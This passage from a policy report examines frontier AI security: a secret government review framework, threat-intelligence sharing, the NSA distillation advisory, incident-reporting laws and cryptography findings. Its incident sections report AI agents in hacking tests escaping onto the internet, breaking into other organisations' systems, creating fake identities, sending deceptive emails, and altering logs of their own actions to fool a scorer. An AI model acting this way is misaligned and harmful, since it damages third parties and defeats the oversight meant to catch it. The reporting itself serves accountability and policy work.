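One reported condition concerns security. Axios' sources said that during the 30 days the model would be in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and that "employees" would have limited access. It is unclear whose employees these would be. If they are officials or contractors, the condition is one of the handling rules in the order. Nolan took the word to mean the developer's staff, who would then have to limit their use of an unreleased model while the government examined it.

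If Nolan is right, this would be the only known part of the framework that affects how a developer protects itself. It would be useful, because internal use exposes a model to insiders and mistakes. But it would apply to one model for a month, and there are no reports of anyone checking compliance.

The review's timing also limits how well it can prevent theft. By the time a model is nearly ready for release, it has been on the developer's servers for months, along with earlier versions that may be almost as capable. A spy could have copied it before the review began. To prevent this, a government would have to examine the company's security before training finished, as the top tier of the RAND proposal would require.

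The results could still show that a model needs stronger protection, but Section 3 leaves what happens next to the developer.

### The dispute over secrecy

The decision not to publish the framework drew criticism. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted it released. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Tech Policy Press compared the order with the approval of drugs and vehicles, where the government publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine.

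Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and noted that the document is still changing, according to Mitchell. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. In September an official told Axios only that the White House "continues to work with industry stakeholders" on carrying out the framework.

National security is a strong reason to keep the tests themselves secret, but a much weaker reason to keep the procedure secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to hide what it can do, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks worry the NSA. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works." Before they could cooperate, companies abroad and allied governments would need to know who may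 submit a model, which officials see it and how those officials must store it. The fact that the rules are changing is also a weak reason to withhold them, since agencies regularly publish drafts.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, went further and called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". The administration's main answer is that the order forbids mandatory licensing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, had also defended the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". But a company with government contracts may not feel free to refuse, and outsiders cannot judge how voluntary the arrangement is while its terms are secret.

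The dispute went to court on 1 September, when the non-profit group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act. The group had asked for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It also sought an injunction to stop agencies from withholding unclassified records (TechRadar). The parties reached an agreement that month, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to release key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

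CAISI has also become less open. In June officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). By 8 November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This could make coordination easier, but it also makes it harder to believe that testers would deliver an unwelcome result about a company the White House favours,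 or a fair one about a company it dislikes.

### Smaller companies and trusted partners

According to Nolan, smaller developers fear that the scheme will help the companies already in it, because customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Nolan also reports that companies working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model at all. Sources disagree about how exclusive the process was. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies attended the briefing, while Forlini's said a variety of smaller ones did.

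The administration has said little in reply beyond not ruling out open models. The framework's design is a partial answer, since Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside it, which would spare them the work of a review. The hypothetical mid-sized developer with 150 employees would probably prefer that, unless a large customer began to ask for proof of government testing.

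The choice of trusted partners may matter more. A hospital network or software firm that gets a powerful hacking model a month early can use it to find and fix its own weaknesses. A competitor without early access has to wait, and attackers may get the model at the same time as it does. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described wide demand for partner status and confusion about the programme.

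### Government access as a new target

Each additional site that holds a model gives thieves another place to steal it from. If a developer's own site has a 5 per cent chance of losing the weights in any year, a permanent second copy at an equally safe government site would raise the combined chance to almost 10 per cent. A copy that officials deleted after 30 days would add only about 0.4 of a percentage point. Short loans therefore carry less risk, but the order has no explicit rule on deletion.

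Governments sometimes lose control of dangerous things. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, and criminals and foreign states soon used some of them.

The administration has responded with the handling rules and with the secure storage and access logs that Axios reported. The risk of theft depends largely on how the agency uses the model. As Defense One noted, the NSA might use a model through a service that the company controls, or run it inside a government system. If the company controls the service, the weights stay with the company, and a thief at the agency could steal only accounts and test results. If the model runs inside a government system, the agency has to protect it as well as the developer does, or the agency becomes the easier target.

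Testing can also go wrong without a thief. In July UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by two models during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to real people. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. It said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, and it began building new network controls and live monitoring. Irregular, a private tester, made a configuration mistake that gave a Meta model unintended internet access during a test, and the model broke into another company's system.

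These incidents are a reason to review the testers' own security before they receive a powerful model. The handling rules would be the obvious place to require this review.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes two changes to the scheme. The federation, a research and policy group, objects that the NSA director both helps set the threshold and decides which models pass it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

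The federation wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and suitable technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers they assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services under FedRAMP. The federation concedes that the extra step would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

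The other proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the heads of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. A water utility or a small software firm could then see whether it qualified, and outsiders could ask why one applicant was accepted and another was not.

Critics want more than independence from developers. The centres get much of their income from the Defense Department, so they might hesitate to contradict the NSA, which is part of the department. Thirty days is also a short time to add a second assessor, so it seems more workable for the centres to check the tests in advance and leave individual models to the agency. This would still answer the federation's main complaint.

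Attackers could reach the model through anyone with early access, so NIST could use the partner criteria to require that partners limit who uses it, keep logs and submit to an outside review. It would be odd, though, to require this of a partner such as a water utility but not of the company that built the model.

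## Sharing threat intelligence and government expertise

A security review can show a company where its defences are weak, but it gives little idea of who is about to attack. Intelligence services sometimes know, because they intercept foreign communications and recruit sources abroad. They also keep records that can reveal a job applicant's ties to a foreign service, employ hackers who have studied such services closely, and have long experience of guarding buildings against spies. Private firms sell threat reports, background checks, penetration tests and guards, but they can't draw on the government's secret information.

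### Turning secrets into warnings

People in the industry have not always found the government's warnings useful. Some told Mitch and colleagues that the information was irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that the number of agencies was confusing. One said agencies sent too much technical detail that firms could get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions.

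That complaint reflects the difference between three levels of intelligence. Tactical information, such as the internet address of a hacker's server, helps a security team today but may be useless next week. Operational information describes a campaign and its methods. Strategic information covers whether a foreign state is trying to steal AI models and how much effort it is making. A developer deciding whether to pay for SL4 protection needs strategic information most, but its own logs contain very little of it.

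An agency can share classified information with a company by writing a "tearline", a version that leaves out anything that might expose the source, or by briefing company employees who hold security clearances.

Suppose an informant reports that a foreign service's hackers are posing as recruiters and sending AI engineers a coding test that installs spyware. An unclassified tearline could list the fake recruiters' web domains and the name of the file. The company's security team could start searching for them within the hour, but its managers would not know whether the hackers were criminals or worked for a state. An employee with a security clearance could hear more detail in a room protected against eavesdropping, but could not repeat it to an uncleared engineer who had to fix the problem. Google already handles classified material, but newer developers may lack both the rooms and the cleared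 staff.

Mitch and colleagues sketch how a warning about a phishing campaign might travel:

1. An intelligence agency writes a tearline and sends it to a single lead agency.
2. The lead agency passes it to AI companies' security teams.
3. The teams search their systems and report back, even if they find nothing.
4. The lead agency combines the replies, removes the companies' names and returns the results to the intelligence agency.
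5. Companies that found traces of the campaign receive more detail.

Intelligence sharing may never start if nobody is collecting intelligence on threats to AI companies, so a RAND study recommends that the government review where those threats rank among its national priorities. Officers may also delay a tearline, the version of an intelligence report written for wider release, to protect a source. The United States has no single lead agency for AI developers, though the study considers CISA or the NSA better suited to intelligence work than CAISI. Companies can also slow the process, because a busy security team gains little by reporting that it found nothing, even though such reports help the government see how far a campaign has spread.

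Sending more warnings may not help, because a team that receives too many may overlook an important one. In a 2019 survey cited in the study, no more than 18 per cent of security staff who used threat intelligence named a government programme as their main source.

### Vetting staff

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways for the government to help vet employees:

- Full clearance: the Defense Department's vetting agency investigates people in sensitive jobs and then keeps checking criminal, financial and terrorism records. Only US citizens qualify.
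- A tailored check: officials look for particular risks, such as links to a foreign intelligence service, and the company decides what to do about the results. This could cover foreign nationals but would need new legal authority.
- Name screening: the company submits names and gets back a pass or a fail. Chemical plants used a similar scheme, which found at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access.

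All three have drawbacks. AI companies depend heavily on researchers born abroad, so a citizenship rule could exclude some of their best people. Employment law also limits what a company can ask. In California, for example, an employer may not ask about criminal history on an initial job application. The vetting agency already has a backlog, and old or incomplete records can block an innocent person.

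Vetting also misses people who turn to theft after they are hired. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and began uploading its files about three years later, so a check when he was hired might well have found nothing. Google's best chance of catching him early was probably to notice the uploads, which didn't require access to government databases.

### Government attack teams and data-centre research

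Government hackers can use classified reports on a foreign intelligence service to imitate how it works. They can also take longer than most commercial testers, whose engagements typically last two to three months. A CISA team spent eight months attacking one civilian federal agency, imitating a state-backed group. CISA found that the agency collected and analysed its activity logs poorly, and that bureaucracy and scattered teams hindered the defenders. The defenders had also relied on known signs of attack, which made it harder to spot other methods. An AI company that only blocked the addresses in each tactical warning would have the same weakness.

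These teams are in short supply. Demand for the military's teams is high, and CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025. AI companies may also fear exposing trade secrets or attracting more official scrutiny. The RAND study suggests starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the attackers work openly alongside the company's defenders. The exercise is a weaker test of whether anyone would notice a real intruder, but it lets both sides build trust and agree on who will see the results.

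The study recommends joint research on data-centre protections that nobody has yet proved at full scale. Confidential computing, for instance, already works on individual AI chips, but the largest data centres may soon contain millions of them. Governments could fund large trials, and agencies that need secure computing themselves could test prototypes of tamper-resistant devices for holding model weights.

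### The offer in Memorandum 11

Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) turned many of these ideas into an instruction. It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. It lists six kinds of help that the partnerships may include:

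- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint AI red-team exercises;
- assistance with vetting staff;
- joint security research that companies could not undertake alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support similar to that given to defence contractors.

The word "may" lets the agencies meet the 3 October 2026 deadline with a few partnerships that offer only some of the six items. The second item is also ambiguous, because "AI red-teaming" often means a model evaluation, which might not test the company's network.

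The section does not name the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, even though CISA has its own red team and long-standing relationships with technology firms. It calls for agencies to coordinate their outreach to companies "when practicable", which only partly addresses the complaint about too many contacts.

Little is public about what followed. In September the NSA and two other agencies published a warning about distillation. On 8 December the NSA said it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency did not describe the help in its statement or name the companies receiving it.

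The NSA was publicly describing the espionage as under way, which is a strategic warning of a sort. But executives would need to know much more about the effort behind the espionage before they could set a security budget. The NSA was also defending itself at the time against reports that it was slowing research, so it had a reason to emphasise cooperation.

### The NSA's security centre

Memorandum 11 tells the NSA director to work through the agency's AI Security Center, which the NSA set up in 2023 and has since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center. The center is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's main office for working with private companies on cyber defence.

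The larger office had enlisted more than a thousand cybersecurity companies by September 2024. That month its head, Kristina Walter, told The Washington Times (2024) that she planned a smaller number of partnerships with leading AI developers. Her team would tell the developers what the NSA knew about states targeting or misusing AI, so that they could disrupt the activity.

Another NSA official described a case in which the agency learned that hackers were targeting a product made by one of its partners. The agency bought one of the devices for its own experts to examine and worked with four companies to reduce the threat. A tearline alone would have achieved less, because the partners also benefited from the NSA's technical work on the device.

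NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* lists three aims for the centre: to find and counter vulnerabilities in AI, build partnerships with industry and experts, and promote good security practices. The centre's mission statement covers national security systems and the defence industry. Mitch and colleagues list threat intelligence and penetration tests among the centre's services for defence contractors.

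A frontier developer with no defence contracts doesn't obviously fit that mission, but the last item in Section 4(c) allows agencies to offer it similar support. However, the memorandum makes everything subject to available funds, and specialists who help an AI company have less time for defence contractors.

### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

The fullest public example of this kind of sharing is the advisory that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued on 8 September. It concerns distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately, with their own models or with a supplier's consent. But a thief can also use distillation to copy some of what makes a model valuable, by asking it millions of questions, without ever accessing its weights.

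The NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) of distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money.

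The agencies told American developers to do three things:

- Detect: look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large business.
- Degrade: subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less.
- Compare: match activity across AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to find campaigns that no single firm can see.

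Comparing activity across suppliers matters because a distiller's accounts look suspicious mainly as a group, and the distiller can make the group harder to see by spreading its requests over several suppliers. In February, Anthropic had accused three of the Chinese companies of making over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a keen programmer might make in a few weeks.

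Degrading answers is riskier. A legitimate business that runs large automated tests could be mistaken for a distiller and get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies say the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for detecting such countermeasures, so they might notice the degraded answers before a legitimate business would.

Because the advisory was public, any developer could read it, including small ones without security-cleared staff. But the companies it accused could read it too, and they learned some of the signs to avoid leaving. A confidential warning could have included more precise signs.

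### Where the evidence came from

American companies were the first to report much of this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that Anthropic traced each campaign to a particular company, partly by matching internet addresses. According to Just Security, OpenAI made similar claims about DeepSeek to a House committee, and Google reported attempts to distill its Gemini models. In June, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) says that the two American developers strongly supported the government's investigation.

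Some of the agencies' evidence presumably came from company logs, but the agencies did not say which details in their accusations came from companies and which from intelligence. The government added to what the companies had published by accusing more firms, listing the models each had allegedly used, and giving its view of what Beijing knew.

Some of the added detail is puzzling. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after that period and months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the distillation dates would still be too early. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems are a reason not to rely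 on every line of the list, though they don't show that the main accusation is false.

### How China and other companies responded

The main public responses came from two Chinese ministries rather than the accused companies. Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". The Commerce Ministry called distillation a normal practice that American companies also used and accused the United States of a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

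Chen and Li (2026) wrote in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, that the advisory contained no evidence. This is an overstatement, since the advisory makes many specific claims and Anthropic had published its own figures. But outsiders cannot check the attributions without the underlying records. The charge of a double standard also has some merit. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* noted that American developers face lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission. Neither argument addresses the alleged use of fake accounts and hidden locations.

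American companies disagreed with each other even before the advisory. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised copying. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar distinction that month. He defended distillation for making smaller, more efficient models but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

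Developers get little help from the law in drawing that line. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that neither Chinese nor American law clearly defines distillation, and that this was why American companies had lobbied instead of suing. For now, developers have to rely largely on detecting distillers and warning each other.

### Sharing between companies

AI companies can warn each other directly instead of going through a government agency, and may prefer to because an agency is more likely than a rival to investigate them. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, announced an agreement under which member firms share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum could be a good place for members to compare accounts they suspect of distilling their models, although developers outside the group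 would not receive the warnings.

Many older industries use an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, which collects reports from its members and circulates them. The information technology industry has one, with special groups for areas such as data centres. The Trump administration proposed a separate centre for AI in July 2025. Mitch and colleagues suggest that an AI group within the information technology centre might be enough, and recommend setting up a new centre only if developers clearly want it. The government has built several sharing platforms that companies barely used.

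Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate before sharing. Customers might sue over the release of their data, and competitors that agree to block the same customer might worry about antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to remove these fears. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack and follow the act's rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. It also lets competitors exchange this information without violating antitrust law, and exempts what they give the government from public records requests.

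Congress wrote the act to expire after ten years. It lapsed at the start of October 2025, and Congress revived it that November, but only until the end of January 2026. A company's lawyers therefore have to check whether the protection is in force before relying on it, which can delay an urgent warning.

The act also may not cover distillation, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service. A developer could argue that using fake identities and evading blocks goes well beyond that, or that its business terms are not consumer terms. But it would want to be fairly sure the act applied before giving customer records to a competitor. Mitch and colleagues recommend that Congress state clearly that the protections cover AI developers and AI-specific vulnerabilities. A clear rule on distillation would also help.

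### Surveillance, favouritism and dependence

People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, so close ties between AI companies and an intelligence agency are bound to cause alarm. Memorandum 11 forbids the national security agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance. But *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

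EPIC's concern was about how agencies deploy AI, but it also applies to shared data. Most warnings about hackers require only addresses, file names and times. Sharing evidence of distillation is more sensitive, because the content of prompts can help reveal it. Companies could reduce the risk by sharing account and network patterns first, and releasing conversations only when a court or a specific law requires it.

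Walter said in 2024 that her office's work with companies played no part in America's offensive cyber operations. Outsiders have no way to check this, and foreign customers may not find it reassuring. She also rejected the idea that partnership would make companies targets, saying foreign hackers were already attacking them. That argument is plausible for the largest developers.

There is also a risk of favouritism. Walter said the NSA would choose AI partners by their importance to national security, but she would not name them. The agency's former director, Paul Nakasone, had recently joined OpenAI's board, although Walter said her team had not dealt with him in that role. It makes sense to reserve scarce attack teams for the companies with the most dangerous models, but sending an unclassified warning to another company takes little effort. Limiting warnings to the biggest developers would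 leave a firm with 150 employees needlessly more vulnerable to theft.

Dependence on the government may be the hardest of these problems to avoid. A company that relies on an agency for warnings and clearances has a reason to please it on other matters, especially if the same government is a large customer that can end its contracts. In *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that the NSA was considering whether to require clearances for some cryptography research and a first look at important findings. The agency replied that its collaboration lets companies develop technology "at full speed with confidence".

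Walter had earlier said that partners could do what they wanted with the information they received. A company can protect that freedom by keeping its own security team and outside testers, so it can manage if the government's help stops. The government could also protect it by putting the terms in writing, including a promise that a company can turn down one request without losing access to urgent warnings.

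## Reporting incidents and sensitive discoveries

Governments also want to hear about attacks that succeed despite warnings. A prompt report can help officials catch the attacker and warn other companies about the method. California, New York and the European Union have each set deadlines for AI companies to report serious incidents, but the two American laws don't require companies to report most thefts of model weights.

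### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to report a "critical safety incident". According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the two laws define the term identically, as does SB 315 in Illinois. Four kinds of event count:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
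- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

New York's RAISE Act originally made the theft or escape of model weights reportable if it gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. The amended act uses California's narrower definition.

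In Europe, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets reporting deadlines that depend on what happened. It gives the copying of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory has to report it even if nobody has been hurt.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
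| Triggers | The four events above | The same four | Serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
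| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Thefts of weights left out | Any that has not led to death or bodily injury | The same | Breaches that are not "serious" and, probably, failed attempts |

The American reports are short. According to IRMI, an insurance research publisher, New York will require the following from January 2027: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The European report also covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

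When a reporting deadline starts running matters as much as its length. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the company determines that an incident occurred, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, so a slow internal investigation postpones it. The European code also calls for companies to keep records before an incident occurs. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered and can easily be overwritten before the company notices the incident.

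### An insider copies the weights

Suppose an engineer at a large developer copies a frontier model's weights onto a personal drive in February 2027. The company finds out on Monday 1 March. The drive is missing, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has used the copy.

California does not require the company to report the copying. It was unauthorised, but nobody has died or been hurt, and the model itself did nothing. Even if the company feared that the engineer was about to sell the drive to terrorists, the 24-hour rule would not apply, because it covers only critical safety incidents and a theft does not become one until it has injured somebody.

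The answer is the same in New York because its law uses the same definition. The law's shorter deadline applies only to incidents that it covers.

Under the European code, the company has to send its first report by 6 March. It is less clear when the updates could stop, since recovering the drive would not prove that no second copy exists. A company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, must still report serious incidents under the AI Act. But the Act defines these by their results, such as deaths or damage to property, so the company's lawyers could argue that a theft that has not yet caused such harm does not count.

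Suppose that in June a stranger uses the stolen model to make a poison, and someone falls ill. The theft then becomes reportable in both states, but the company first has to learn that its model was involved. By then the police will have lost three months they could have spent looking for the drive.

The company could choose to call the FBI on 1 March, and many would, if only to get the drive back. Two House bills would make reporting mandatory. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it causes harm. Companies would have 72 hours to report it, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) also covers attempted thefts that the developer thinks had a credible chance of success.

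### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023, when reporting was entirely optional, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The intruder took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a meeting that April and informed the board. The public learned of the breach from The New York Times in July 2024.

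According to the newspaper, executives decided against an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the agencies best placed to check did not hear about the intrusion. Other developers also went more than a year without being warned that their staff forums might be worth protecting.

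The newer laws in California and New York would not require a report of this breach today, because the hacker took algorithmic secrets rather than model weights and nobody was hurt. A company that had signed the European code would have to decide whether the breach was "serious".

### The 2026 breaches by companies' own models

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had stopped the attack but did not know whose agent was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert, and a day later OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. They had been taking a test of their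 hacking skills.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the company found, in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. An outside firm's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that it was not.

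| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised activity | Build-up from May, main attack 8 to 13 July | Three incidents, the earliest in April |
| Company finds out | 20 July | 23 to 24 July |
| Company tells those affected | About 21 July | 27 July |
| Company tells the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the attack, but nearly all of that time passed before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the affected organisations within about three days of finding out, so even New York's deadline would not have made them much faster. The long delays were in noticing the incidents, which took OpenAI more than a week and Anthropic about three months for its earliest one. A legal deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten those delays, and a company that monitors its models less closely will find fewer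 incidents to report.

Two of the three victim organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, restricted researchers' access to it, and tightened its infrastructure controls, which slowed research somewhat (OpenAI, 2026). It later said it was monitoring agents' reasoning and actions more closely. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. It promised more continuous monitoring, better tools for investigations, and stricter checks on the outside firms that run its tests.

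The disclosures were fuller than any existing American law would have required, but the companies chose what to include. OpenAI conceded in August that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It had asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what its agents did. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Reuters then connected OpenAI to a separate incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

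### How officials responded

California's emergency office decided that SB 53 did not require a report of the OpenAI breach. Jonathan Snow, one of the office's deputy directors, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Arnold and Llerena had reached a more tentative view in July. Three of the four triggers plainly did not apply because nobody was physically hurt. Whether the fourth applied was debatable. The models had got around their restrictions in a test that was not designed to provoke deception, but it was not obvious that they had deceived OpenAI or that the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

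Later evidence strengthened the case for a report. METR and Redwood found that some agents had altered records of their own actions to fool the test's automatic scorer, which looks much more like deception. The emergency office still defended its position, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

SB 53 requires a company to decide whether a model was deceptive, and whether the danger has grown, before it can know whether it must tell anyone. This is a flaw in the law, because officials can usually settle those questions only after an investigation. Arnold and Llerena instead propose requiring a brief notice for a wide range of events, such as any theft of a model or unexpected display of hacking ability, and keeping the narrow definitions for more burdensome reports.

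California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the breach. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success. Federal agencies waited until October to publish voluntary guidance on test environments. OpenAI now wants California to toughen SB 53, although it opposed a stricter state bill in 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

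### Discoveries that are dangerous in themselves

A company may also have something to report when no one has breached its security. If its model finds a weakness that affects millions of computers, attackers who learned of it could do great damage. None of the three sets of rules clearly covers such a discovery, because no incident has occurred yet.

The most important case so far concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transactions and private messages secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

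The companies did not keep every such finding secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The discoveries that the companies took to the government affected systems people were using, so publishing the method would have helped attackers before anyone could switch to something safer.

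In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) summarises the report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writing that any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports.

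One reason for the reported request was fear that China might steal the work. That fear is reasonable because a mathematical method may fit in a few pages of notes, which a researcher could memorise.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or the exact timing of their discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their public and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement did not mention a pause.

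It did cite an argument against a pause, which Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, had made the day before. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that companies should be careful about how they disclose discoveries but should not slow the research itself. Goldwasser writes that people trust encryption because experts have tried for decades to break it. She also thinks it unrealistic to expect mathematical discoveries to stay within one country or a handful of companies, so a pause by some researchers would leave their adversaries free to find the same weaknesses. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

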